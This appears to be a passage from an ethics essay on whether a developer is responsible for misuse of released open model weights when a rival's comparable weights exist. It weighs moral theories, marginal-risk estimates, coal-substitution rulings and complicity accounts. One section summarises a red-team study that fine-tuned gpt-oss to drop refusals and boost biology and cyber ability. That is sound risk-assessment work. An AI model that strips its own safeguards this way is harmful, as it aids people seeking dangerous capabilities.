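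Chappell (2020), in *Who's Responsible for Offset Harms?*, defends this outlook with a puzzle from Caspar Hare. A woman called Polluter has a barrel of toxic waste. She sees her neighbour about to pour a similar barrel into the river, pays him to dispose of it safely, and then pours in her own. The waste ruins a farm downstream. Chappell blames the neighbour, though most people would blame Polluter. Without Polluter, the neighbour's waste would have ruined the farm, so she can truthfully tell the farmers that they are no worse off because of her. If the neighbour had not been there, she would have found another way to deal with her barrel.

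The verdict changes if Polluter would have dumped her barrel anyway and paid the neighbour only to ease her conscience. Either person's presence would then have been enough to ruin the farm, and Chappell is inclined to hold both responsible, the neighbour more so.

If A released its weights only because B's were already out, there would have been no attack without B, so Chappell's reasoning puts the responsibility on B, even though nobody used B's weights. If A would have released its weights regardless of what B did, it can at best share the responsibility. A's plans before B's release therefore matter a great deal. Polluter also paid to keep one barrel out of the river, which counts in her favour, while A took nothing out of circulation.

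Hare objected with the case of a man floating helplessly in the sea as a shark heads for him. You pull him into your boat, somebody offers you ten dollars to throw him back, and you do. He is no worse off than if you had never come along, but you are obviously to blame for his death. Chappell agrees, and concedes that it isn't always a defence that your presence made things no worse. When lives are at stake, Polluter may have to both pay off her neighbour and keep her own barrel out of the river.

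The shark case is less of a problem for A than for Polluter. You could have saved the man by leaving him in the boat, and Polluter could have saved the farm by going home after she had paid. If step 1 is true, A could not have saved anybody by holding back. A's victims fare the same whether we imagine A absent or present but restrained, so Hare's objection does not apply to A. A consequentialist who accepts step 1 should probably accept the conclusion too, apart from the side effects that Glover described.

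### Why an unneeded contribution might still be wrong

People who think A did wrong need to explain how a harm can count against an act even though the harm would have happened without it. There are at least four recent attempts, most written with climate change in mind.

Barry and Øverland imagine Robinson, who lives on a small island in a lake. Tom and 50 other people shovel garden waste into the lake, the water rises, and Robinson drowns. Forty loads would have been enough to drown him, so he would have died even without Tom's. Still, it seems someone could rightly use force to stop the 51, and could impose a greater burden on them than on a bystander. A sceptic who thinks Tom has no reason to keep his waste out of the lake will find that hard to explain.

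Barry and Øverland's explanation is that Tom risks becoming one of the people who actually flood the island. If the loads go in one after another, the first 40 drown Robinson and the last 11 come too late. Tom does not know his place in the order, so he has a 40-in-51 chance (about 78 per cent) of being among the killers. The reason against shovelling grows with that chance and with how bad the outcome is. Tom may not shovel just to help a friend tidy her garden, for example. But the reason is weaker than the ordinary reason against killing. Tom may shovel if that is the only way to save someone else's life, which would be impermissible if Robinson would otherwise have survived.

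*Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) asks why it is wrong to be among the first 40. On the comparative account, Tom does not harm Robinson even if he is one of them, because Robinson would have drowned anyway. Tom may have made Robinson drown a few minutes sooner, which is a real difference, but one driver's effect on the details of climate change is minuscule. The paper also argues that a small chance of being among the actual causes is too easily outweighed by the benefits of the act.

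*Why Making No Difference Makes No Moral Difference* (Tiefensee, 2019) argues that it is arbitrary to excuse one contributor because others would have been enough. Suppose 30 units of carbon dioxide trigger climate change. Charles's driving emits 10 units, Elizabeth's 15, Philip's 20 and Harry's 10. Philip and any one of the others emit enough to trigger it, and so do the other three together, so no single driver is needed. Charles can say that Philip and Elizabeth would have triggered climate change without him, but Elizabeth can say the same of Philip and Charles. These groups differ only in their members, which is no basis for holding one responsible and excusing another, so either all the drivers are responsible or none of them is.

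To show that all the drivers are responsible, Tiefensee starts with a world in which only Charles and Philip drive. Each is needed for the harm to occur, and both are clearly responsible. Then Elizabeth and Harry start driving too. It would be strange if this removed Charles and Philip's responsibility, since they are doing exactly what they did before.

However, someone who accepts step 3 won't find this strange. They think Charles was responsible because he could have prevented the harm by staying at home, which he can no longer do once the others start driving. Tiefensee needs another reason why this change should not matter. Tiefensee also doesn't claim that every such act is wrong, and accepts that Charles would have no reason to give up his drives if emissions had triggered climate change 40 years ago and it could get no worse.

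Nefsky agrees with the sceptics that some contributions are pointless, but argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Many people who vote in a large election don't expect to decide it, but think their vote does something towards getting their candidate elected, and Nefsky thinks they are right. Whether an act can help depends on whether the outcome is still open at the time. It must be possible that the outcome will fail to happen because there are too few such acts, and possible that it will happen because there are enough. Passengers might, for example, bail out a ship whose automatic pumps are certain to start before it sinks. If they empty it before the pumps start, every bucketful is part of the cause of the ship's survival, but none of them helps, because the ship was never going to sink.

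This fits voting and driving well. On Nefsky's account, the resulting duty is imperfect, which means that people must hold back often enough over time but not on every occasion. That is sensible for car journeys but less useful for judging a single release that nobody can undo. The reason to hold back also weakens as the outcome becomes more settled, so it is weakest when the excuse that others would act anyway is most tempting. Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* raises the deeper objection that the account gives problematic results in some cases and that people's reason for acting cannot be the one Nefsky identifies.

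Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, argues that an act that doesn't change whether an outcome occurs can still make a difference by making the outcome more secure, meaning roughly that more things would have to go differently to prevent it. For example, a candidate's win is a little more secure with a lead of 101 votes than with a lead of 100. On Gunnemyr's account, we have a reason to make good outcomes more secure and to avoid making bad ones more secure, as long as the relevant possibilities include some in which the outcome occurs and some in which it doesn't.

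This suits back-ups particularly well. With only B's weights out, a single setback, such as a flaw in B's model, could stop the misuser, but with A's weights out too, it would take two. Whether A had a reason to hold back, however, depends on which possibilities we count as relevant. It had one if we include the possibility that B's model would not have worked for the misuser, but not if we take the misuser's success for granted. A consequentialist will also ask why security should matter in itself, since the victims are no worse off if the attack was nearly certain than if it was merely likely.

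### What the accounts imply for A

Drivers and people with shovels take part in the harm themselves, whereas A supplied something that another person chose to misuse. Barry and Øverland explicitly leave aside people who only enable a harm, and A may be one of them. If the accounts do apply to developers, they imply roughly the following for the already-available case. The last column adds nine more comparable models to show how much A's replaceability matters in each account.

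| Account | Does the attack count against A's release? | With nine more comparable models out |
|---|---|---|
| Chappell | No, if the misuser would have switched and A released only because B had | No change |
| Barry and Øverland | Yes, in proportion to the chance that the misuser would pick A's weights | The chance falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 11 if the misuser picks at random |
| Tiefensee | Yes, as much as if B had never released | No change |
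| Nefsky | Only if the attack was still open when A released | Probably not, as the attack is closer to settled |
| Gunnemyr | Yes, if the relevant possibilities include the attack's failing | Yes, though A's release probably adds less |

Tiefensee and Nefsky disagree the most. For Tiefensee, B's release cannot reduce A's responsibility, because it is just another person doing the same kind of thing. A's defence is even weaker than Charles's, since Charles can point to other drivers whose emissions really were enough to cause the harm, whereas nobody ran B's weights. For Nefsky, B's release may have settled whether the harm would happen, in which case A's weights were like the passengers' buckets.

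In the assassin case, if the back-up was certain to fire, the assassin's shot was superfluous in Nefsky's sense, so the idea of helping cannot explain what was wrong with it. Tiefensee's argument can explain this. But as we have seen, our judgment that the shot was wrong may rest largely on the assassin's intention, so the case gives only modest support to Tiefensee's verdict on A.

Barry and Øverland take a middle position that seems easier to defend than either. The back-up weakens the reason against A's release without removing it, so a benefit that could never justify enabling an avoidable attack might justify enabling this one. The benefit would have to be morally important and one that B's weights did not already provide. Revenue would not be enough. Barry and Øverland hold that if Tom turns out to be among those who flooded the island, he has no claim to keep what he gained and also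 owes compensation. By the same reasoning, A would have no claim to keep what it earned from the release once the misuser had used A's weights.

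## Estimating what one more release adds

If B's weights weaken the case against A's release without removing it, someone has to work out by how much. A has an interest in believing that the attack would have happened anyway. Researchers usually test such claims by estimating marginal risk.

### Choosing a baseline

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, brought marginal risk into the debate about open weights. They meant the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open models create beyond closed models and older technologies such as web search. For example, a language model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but this adds little if the same information is already on the internet. Their method has six steps, which they apply to one kind of misuse at a time:

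1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. None of the six showed by itself that open models had increased the risk, though that didn't make them wrong. Kapoor and colleagues also sketched two assessments of their own. They rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They rated the marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without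 consent as considerable, because users could adapt open models to depict a particular person and easily get round any safeguards.

These judgements are about open models as a class, but A's defence is about releasing one more. Open image models together added a great deal to the second problem. But many were already available, and some could run on a phone, so the next one may have added very little. A critic who compares A's release with a world without open models will therefore get a much higher figure than A, who compares it with a world that contains B's release.

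The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a baseline that suits A better because it includes existing models. B's weights are part of that baseline in the already-available case, but A needs a forecast to include them in the would-follow case. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical situations, so A can use a forecast but has to defend it as one.

Closed models are a third possible baseline. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing and an outside audit for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for models well below them. This may be a sensible way to ration scrutiny, but it is a poor measure of what a release gives a misuser whom closed providers would refuse or cut off. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months. A model could therefore be well behind the best closed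 models and still be the most dangerous one anyone can download. Tse and colleagues partly allow for this by asking developers to assess what a skilled team could get out of the weights through fine-tuning. They also found that, as of November 2026, most evaluations still failed to compare models systematically with existing alternatives.

### What A's weights can add when B's are out

Two models with similar overall scores may differ in how useful they are to a misuser, for instance because one runs on a much cheaper machine. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups of potential misusers, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with resources like a developer's. If only the best-resourced group can run B's model, but A's runs on a single rented server, A's release helps people whom B's did not. The difference shrinks if somebody publishes a smaller or simpler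 version of B's model.

The models' safeguards may also differ in how hard they are to remove, and A may not know which are easier. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets when it trained gpt-oss. The model still did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without the cut. Other developers have had more success with filtering training data, as Casper and colleagues note, but developers often publish too little about their methods for anyone to compare them.

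A model that comes with good tools, such as software that lets it search the web or run code, may be more useful to an attacker than its score suggests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains from their hostile training in biology to a browsing tool and to the removal of refusals. A model can also be unremarkable overall but unusually strong in one dangerous field, which an average over many tests would hide.

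A second model can make the first more useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that misusers may be able to study open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Someone with both A's and B's weights could also check one model's answers against the other's, which helps if the models tend to make different mistakes. A misuser who uses both models this way might not have succeeded with only one.

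Finally, A's release may affect what B does. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba followed within weeks with models of similar ability and no comparable safety evaluations. Both companies may well have planned those releases long before. But if A's release makes B more likely to publish, or to publish sooner, the estimate of what A's release adds should include some of the harm done with B's weights. In that case, A also could not treat B's later release as proof that B would have published anyway.

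### Putting a number on a rival's plans

All of this applies even when B's weights are already out. If B would have released later anyway, A's release also brings the danger forward. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much that can matter.

Suppose A's weights would lead to 2 units of harm a month for 36 months, after which better defences make them useless to attackers. With no rival, the release adds 72 units. Now suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that B will publish comparable weights after six months, and a 20 per cent chance that it never will. If B follows, A's release adds only the first six months of harm. If B does not, it adds all 36 months:

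(0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 36) × 2 = 24 units

An 80 per cent chance of replacement therefore reduces the added harm by two thirds. Most of what remains, 14.4 of the 24 units, comes from the 20 per cent chance that B never publishes. In general, the added harm is h × (p × d + (1 − p) × T), where h is the monthly harm, p the chance that B follows, d its delay in months and T the length of the whole period in months.

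| Chance that B follows | B's delay | Harm added by A's release | Part due to the chance that B never publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 72 | 72 |
| 50% | 6 months | 42 | 36 |
| 80% | 6 months | 24 | 14.4 |
| 80% | 12 months | 33.6 | 14.4 |
| 95% | 6 months | 15 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 6 months | 12 | 0 |

Even if A is certain that B will publish, A still adds 12 units by publishing six months earlier. A can also easily use the wrong probability in the formula, which needs the chance that B would publish *if A held back*. Suppose A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B will publish after seeing A do so, but only a 50 per cent chance if A does not. The correct estimate is then 42 units, not the 24 that A would get by using 80 per cent.

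The calculation also assumes that the danger ends on a fixed date. If the harm instead lasted 36 months from the first release, B's release would cause the same 72 units, only six months later. A's release would then add to the total only if B would never have published, and the estimate would fall to 14.4. Which assumption is better depends on what ends the danger. If defenders are already fixing a known problem, they will finish at about the same time whoever publishes first, so a delay prevents some of the harm. If they start work only when attacks begin, a delay mostly postpones the harm.

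Another assumption in A's favour is that a second set of weights adds no harm once the first is out. Suppose that having both available raises the harm from 2 units a month to 2.2, perhaps because A's model is cheaper to run. That adds 4.8 units to the 80 per cent example. In the already-available case, where the simple formula gives zero because there is no delay, A's release would add 7.2 units over the 36 months.

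B's release would make the benefits of A's release replaceable, as well as the harms. Suppose A's weights would also give honest users 3 units of benefit a month. Without a rival, releasing them would bring 108 units of benefit and 72 of harm. With an 80 per cent chance that B follows in six months, A's release would add 36 units of benefit and 24 of harm. Both fall by two thirds, so a release that would have done more harm than good without a rival still does so with one. To justify such a release by pointing to B, A has to show that B's weights would replace the harm more completely than the benefit. This might be true if, for example, A's model worked well in languages that B's handled badly and misusers didn't need those languages.

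### What OpenAI measured before releasing gpt-oss

Real developers don't have a figure for monthly harm, so they compare what models can do. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI compared its capabilities with those of models that were already available.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained gpt-oss for misuse to find out what a capable attacker could get out of it. They imagined an attacker with expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers its trainers want, to make gpt-oss comply with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell close to zero, and it kept its general abilities. The team then trained it further in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

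In biology they compared the result with three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | How the maliciously trained gpt-oss did |
|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | About as well as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three |
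| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Clearly better than its competitors |
| Four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528, the only open rival tested |

Whether these models are "comparable" depends on which row matters to the misuser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing what open models could do. OpenAI said more simply, in the model card published with gpt-oss, that the release would not significantly advance the frontier. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) summarises the same study as concluding that the release could add new biological risks. Both summaries are accurate. They disagree over whether a small addition matters, which it may when the possible harm is a catastrophe.

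The cybersecurity tests could not support a no-difference argument because they included no rival open model. The team compared gpt-oss only with o3, a closed OpenAI model, which matched or beat it throughout. Without hints, every model failed every exercise in simulated computer networks. These results suggested that gpt-oss was not very dangerous in cybersecurity in 2025, but they did not show whether other open models were just as dangerous.

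The biology comparison has errors in both directions. The team did not give the rival models the same malicious training or tools, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them and probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead. This is the safer error for a developer to make, because a rival that still scores higher is very likely more capable. But the training dataset was fairly small and the tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. Some results were uncertain by several points. The scores also left out how easy each model was to run or fine-tune, and how often it made things up.

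METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed how OpenAI did the fine-tuning but did not assess the merits of releasing the weights, leaving that decision to OpenAI. Özcan and colleagues object that the company relied on its own internal framework and on a "moving target", since the models available for comparison keep changing. The objection is fair, but any honest estimate of marginal risk has to change as the alternatives do. The more serious problem for A is that comparisons go out of date quickly. Open models have become much more capable since August 2025, so a developer that releases a model today learns little from how gpt-oss compared with Kimi K2.

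### Whether the models helped in the first place

Test scores measure what a model can answer, not what a person can accomplish with it. If A's model gives the misuser no real help, there is no help for B's weights to replace, and A can defend its release without mentioning B.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the laboratory work of producing a virus. The researchers who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

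Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People in that group also tended to get further through the individual steps, even when they did not finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

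The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile effect. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

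A could reasonably argue that the weights made little difference to laboratory work for a novice with a model from mid-2025. The argument is much weaker for a trained biologist, who can spot a wrong answer and ask better questions, and weaker still for the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. An average is also weak evidence about a particular attacker. If investigators find that the misuser solved a crucial problem with A's weights, A cannot answer that most students in a trial would have got stuck anyway.

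If A then argued that B's weights would have solved the same problem, A would need separate evidence for that claim. Hong and colleagues gave participants a choice of several closed models, so they did not measure whether replacing one open model with another would have changed anything.

### Coal that somebody else would have dug up

Courts have had to decide how much evidence a claim like A's requires, mostly in fossil fuel cases. A company or government argues that stopping a project would not reduce emissions because other producers would supply the same fuel, an argument lawyers call market substitution.

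The US Bureau of Land Management approved leases to expand coal mines on the assumption that the same amount of coal would come from elsewhere if it refused. In 2017 a US appeals court called this assumption arbitrary because nothing in the bureau's records supported it. The bureau had not looked at how easily other mines could fill the gap, or at what price. The court also found the assumption irrational as economics, because when less coal is available, the price tends to rise and buyers tend to use less of it.

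An Australian court went further in 2019. Gloucester Resources wanted to open the Rocky Hill mine in New South Wales to produce coal for steelmaking. It argued that if the court refused, companies would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia instead, perhaps with higher emissions. The judge held that the company had not shown this. Those countries might not approve new mines, especially if a rich country like Australia set an example by refusing one, and the company had offered no evidence about the prices and supplies that substitution would depend on. Dutch judges had already rejected their own government's similar claim that stricter emissions targets would drive companies abroad, because the government had failed to show that they would.

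The Australian judge had a second objection, which better evidence could not have answered. The judge reasoned that if a mine's effects on the environment are unacceptable, they don't become acceptable because another mine might have the same effects. This is a moral claim as much as a legal one, and anyone who accepts the third step of the no-difference argument will reject it. Climate change was not the court's main reason for refusing the mine.

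There is some tension in the ruling, because the judge treated the mine's benefits as replaceable but its harms as not proven to be. When the company argued that the world needed its coal for steel, the judge replied that existing and approved Australian mines could meet the demand. But if those mines would have supplied the same steelmakers, much of the burning would presumably have happened anyway. The judge's position is defensible because the company was asking for permission and so had to prove its case. A critic of A who says that honest users could rely on B's weights, but doubts that the misuser would have done so, should be ready to explain why honest users and the misuser differ.

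In *Milieudefensie v. Shell*, the burden fell on the other side. Milieudefensie, an environmental group, wanted a court to make Shell cut its emissions by 45 per cent by 2030, including emissions from customers who burn its fuel. The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) held that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, and thought it plausible that the world would have to restrict the supply of fossil fuels as well as the demand. But it rejected the 45 per cent order, as the law firm Stibbe's *No reduction order for Shell on appeal* explains. The figure was a global average, and the court was not persuaded that it fitted Shell's products and customers. The court gave an example in which substitution favours Shell. If Shell sells gas to a firm that used to burn another supplier's coal, Shell's emissions rise while the world's may fall.

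A developer might make a similar argument if its well-protected model drew users away from a more dangerous one. The developer would have to show that people switched, and the argument would be less persuasive about misusers, who have good reason to keep the more dangerous model.

Closing a coal mine makes the remaining coal scarcer, because each tonne can be burned only once. People can copy model weights without limit, so if B's are already out, A's restraint will not make them scarcer or more expensive. B's release has also happened, whereas the mines in India and Indonesia were speculative. When B's weights are already available, A can therefore make a stronger argument than Gloucester Resources did, provided it has tested both models on what the misuser needed.

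In the would-follow case A has no such advantage, because B might reconsider if A holds back. A would need evidence that B in particular would still release, such as a finished model, an announced date and a record of publishing weights when competitors had not. The general claim that somebody will publish such a model sooner or later would not be enough.

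## Complicity in what users do with released weights

The misuser is a person who decided to attack, although when we estimate what A's release adds, we treat the misuser almost as a natural process that responds to whichever weights are available. A can argue in its defence that because the attacker made this decision, the attacker is responsible for the attack and the supplier is not. A's critics can reply that people who contribute to someone else's wrong share responsibility for it, which philosophers and lawyers call complicity.

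### The misuser's free choice

Criminal law in Britain and America gives some support to the view that developers who release model weights are not responsible for the harm users deliberately do with them. Under the autonomy doctrine, one person's free and deliberate act breaks the connection between an earlier person's act and the harm that follows. Blomberg (2023) argues in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* that morality contains no such rule.

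Blomberg compares two cases in which a man called Stringer wants Mouzone dead. In the first, Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, knowing the shot has an 80 per cent chance of killing him. In the second, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the partner of an armed robber called Omar, who thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, knowing there is an 80 per cent chance that Omar will kill Mouzone as a result. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely decides to act on it and shoots Mouzone dead.

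Stringer directly controls only a small movement in each case, of his finger in the first and of his lips and tongue in the second. He is to blame for the death because he made that movement intending Mouzone to die, and Mouzone died in the way he expected. Since this is true of both cases, Blomberg concludes that Stringer is fully to blame in both. Omar is fully to blame for the killing too. The two men do not have a fixed amount of blame to divide between them, so Omar's guilt does not reduce Stringer's.

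In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) rejects the objection that nobody can cause another person's free choice. He argues that someone who pays a hitman plainly causes the killing. The hitman might change his mind, but the wind might also change after someone throws a ball, and we still say the thrower caused the ball to land where it did.

Even if these arguments are right, A is less guilty than Stringer, who intended the killing and knew Omar well enough to predict it. A intended no attack and knew only that some stranger might carry one out. Blomberg thinks it plausible that people who recklessly or negligently bring about someone else's wrongdoing are also to blame for it, though not fully.

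### Killers, accomplices and partners

Even if A shares the blame, A did not kill the victims. On Gardner's definition, to kill is to cause a death other than by contributing to a killing by someone else. A parent who goes away for a month and leaves a toddler locked in the house without food kills the child. If the parent instead fails to stop somebody from poisoning the child, the poisoner is the killer and the parent is at most an accomplice. In the attack, the misuser is what lawyers call the principal, the person who commits the wrong, and A can be only an accomplice.

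People who commit a wrong together are more than accomplices. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Chiara Lepora of Médecins Sans Frontières and the philosopher Robert Goodin call such people, including a bank robber's getaway driver, co-principals and hold that each bears full responsibility for the outcome. A would be a co-principal only if it had planned the attack with the misuser. Lepora and Goodin also describe people who are less than accomplices because they have some connection with a wrong but contribute nothing to it. Someone who pardons a crime that is already over is one example, though that person may have behaved badly in some other way.

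### Kutz: taking part

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, developed an account of complicity on which a person can be complicit in a harm whether or not they made a difference to it. *Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz 2000) applies this account to the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Some 8,000 airmen took part in raids that started a firestorm, and each could truthfully say that the city would have burned even without him.

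According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a report of a talk by Kutz, the airmen's defence relies on two assumptions that most people learn as children: that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and only if they could control whether it happened. Kutz rejects both. He holds that each airman is accountable in some form simply because he intended to do his part in the bombing, which Kutz calls a participatory intention. How others should respond to the airman depends on further details, such as his role and their own relation to the victims.

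On this account, A's complicity does not depend on whether someone else would have supplied the weights. If A had supplied them to a terrorist group as part of the group's campaign, it could not excuse itself by saying that B would have done so instead. But A published its weights for anybody to download and had no part in the misuser's plan, so it lacked a participatory intention and was not complicit. *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (Lawson 2013) would extend Kutz's principle to people who participate knowingly, which might cover an employee who dislikes a group's aims but keeps working for it. A's case is different from the employee's because A never joined a group.

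Lepora and Goodin think Kutz fails to distinguish participating in a project from contributing to it. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout troop contributes to its project without joining the troop. Similarly, the United States could lend Britain ships for a war without entering the war. If contributing is enough for complicity, A's lack of a participatory intention shows only that A was not a participant.

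The Dresden case is also a weaker reason to give up on causation than it may seem. By the NESS test, each airman whose bombs fed the fire may have contributed to the firestorm, even though it would have happened without his bombs.

### Gardner: help that really helps

Gardner holds that an accomplice must contribute causally to the principal's wrong, but the contribution need not be necessary. Suppose someone lends tools to a burglar, who uses them to break into a house but could have got in without them. The lender is complicit because the tools helped. If the burglar had left them in the van, the lender would have tried to help and failed, which may be wrong but is not complicity. By the same reasoning, A can be complicit in the already-available case but not in the not-used case.

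To explain why the lender should care about helping with a burglary that will happen anyway, Gardner discusses an arms dealer who says that if he doesn't sell the weapons, somebody else will. The dealer points out that the total number of arms deals stays the same. Gardner replies that the dealer adds his own deals and removes the ones his competitors would have made. He can't simply cancel one against the other, because he has to answer for his own deals and not for theirs. He may cite the deals he prevented only if he sold arms *in order to* prevent them, and a dealer who sells for the money did not.

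The same argument applies to A. Its release led to an attack with A's weights and prevented one that would otherwise have used B's. A can cite the prevented attack as a justification only if it released its weights to keep people from misusing B's, and companies rarely publish models for that reason.

Gardner rejects the view that help counts as complicity only if it leads to more wrongs than there would otherwise have been, which would clear most replaceable suppliers. He insists that a dealer must still justify his own deals. Sluiter and Yau, in *Aiding and Abetting and Causation in the Commission of International Crimes*, mistakenly attribute the rejected view to Gardner.

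Gardner's argument is less convincing against a developer that did think about B. Suppose A wanted to help honest users, worried about misuse, and decided to publish only after confirming that B's weights already gave misusers everything that A's would. A's purpose in releasing was not to prevent attacks with B's weights, so A fails Gardner's test. Still, B's release was part of A's reasoning, because A took it to mean that honest users could benefit without additional harm to anybody. It seems too strict to treat this developer like a dealer who never thought about the victims and mentioned his competitors only in court. A consequentialist who accepts the third step of the no-difference argument will add that this developer had nothing to justify.

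Some forms of complicity may depend on replaceability, while others do not. *An ethical defense of safer supply* discusses the work of the philosopher Gregory Mellema, who distinguishes enabling a harm from facilitating it. If Red sells Pat the gun used in a murder, Red enables the murder even if Pat could have bought a gun elsewhere or used a kitchen knife. To facilitate the murder, Red must make it more likely, for example by telling Pat where to find the victim. If B's weights are already available, A may have enabled the attack without facilitating it.

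### Lepora and Goodin: degrees of complicity

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, separate the question of whether somebody is complicit from the question of how much. To be complicit at all, a person must meet three conditions:

- The person contributed to the wrong, and not by accident or involuntarily.
- The person knew, or culpably failed to know, that the act would contribute.
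- The person knew, or culpably failed to know, that what the other person was doing was wrong.

Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes matters worse, but it isn't a condition. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, gives their formula for the degree of blame:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the helper's responsibility for helping, which depends on how voluntary the help was and on what the helper knew or should have known. B is the badness of the wrong, C is the size of the contribution, and S is the extent to which the helper shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has an R of zero, so the whole sum is zero. A developer who does not want an attack has an S of zero, which removes only the second part.

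Other suppliers affect C, mainly through what Lepora and Goodin call centrality. This is the share of the likely ways of committing the wrong, weighted by probability, in which the help would be necessary. Suppose A expects that if somebody attacks, there is a 60 per cent chance that they will use A's weights and a 40 per cent chance that they will use B's. Suppose also that B's weights would have been good enough for two thirds of the attackers who would use A's. The attack would then need A's release in 20 per cent of the likely cases, giving a centrality of 0.2. (It would be 0.6 if we counted A's help as necessary whenever the attacker relied on it. But Lepora and Goodin discuss a firing squad whose four bullets strike at once, and say that each shot would have been essential only if the other guns had jammed. That favours the lower figure.)

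If more rivals published comparable weights, A's centrality would fall further, but it would not reach zero while there was a realistic chance that somebody would need A's model specifically. Even with low centrality, A could bear a good deal of blame if the wrong were very bad. For example, if A's centrality were 0.2, A would be twice as much to blame as the only possible supplier of a model used for a wrong one tenth as bad, everything else being equal.

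Many people's choices come between the release and an attack, which makes A's contribution, C, less proximate and so reduces it. But nobody can take back the weights once they are released, and Lepora and Goodin count an irreversible contribution as a larger one.

They also judge the contribution by what the helper could have expected at the time, so a back-up assassin makes a potentially essential contribution even if the first assassin succeeds. In the not-used case, this has the odd result that A might be complicit in an attack carried out entirely with B's weights. The result is easier to accept for the assassin, who had joined the plot, than for a developer whose model the attacker never opened.

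| Account | What makes a helper complicit | What other suppliers change | Is A complicit in the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutz | Intending to do one's part in the wrong | Nothing | No, as A took no part in it |
| Gardner | Help that actually contributed | Nothing, unless the helper acted to prevent their wrongs | Possibly, if the misuser used A's weights |
| Lepora and Goodin | A voluntary contribution, with knowledge or culpable ignorance | They reduce the size of the contribution | To some degree, if A knew or should have known that it was contributing to a wrong |

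### What a developer can know about strangers

Most examples of complicity involve a helper who knows the wrongdoer. A general-purpose release reaches everyone, and A has no particular wrongdoer in view. Lawyers distinguish four states of mind that a developer in this position might have:

- Purpose: A publishes the weights so that somebody will carry out an attack.
- Knowledge: A is practically certain that somebody will.
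- Recklessness: A is aware of a serious and unjustified risk that somebody will, and publishes anyway.
- Negligence: A is unaware of the risk, but a reasonable developer would have noticed it.

Hardly any developer would release a model in order to help users do harm. Whether a developer knows that users will do harm is a harder question. A may be practically certain that somebody will commit fraud with its model, but not that anyone will use it to kill hundreds of people. Even when A is certain that some users will do harm, it doesn't know which ones. A company that sells millions of kitchen knives also knows that a few buyers will stab someone, and most people don't call it an accomplice to those stabbings. The law often requires more than this kind of knowledge. *Beyond the Present-Fault Paradigm* interprets English law as requiring an accomplice to intend the principal's future acts.

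Recklessness is the more realistic charge against A, and B's release matters more to it than to any other state of mind. Taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustified, so A can argue that publishing was reasonable because it added little danger. Critics may answer that A should have considered the risk that *its own* weights would help somebody commit an atrocity. B's release lowers that risk only to the extent that misusers choose B's model instead. Gardner's reasoning about the arms dealer supports the critics, while a consequentialist would side with A.

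B's release does little to excuse a negligent developer. If A never tested its model for dangerous abilities, A had no good reason to believe that B's weights were comparable.

### A supplier who could not blame his competitors

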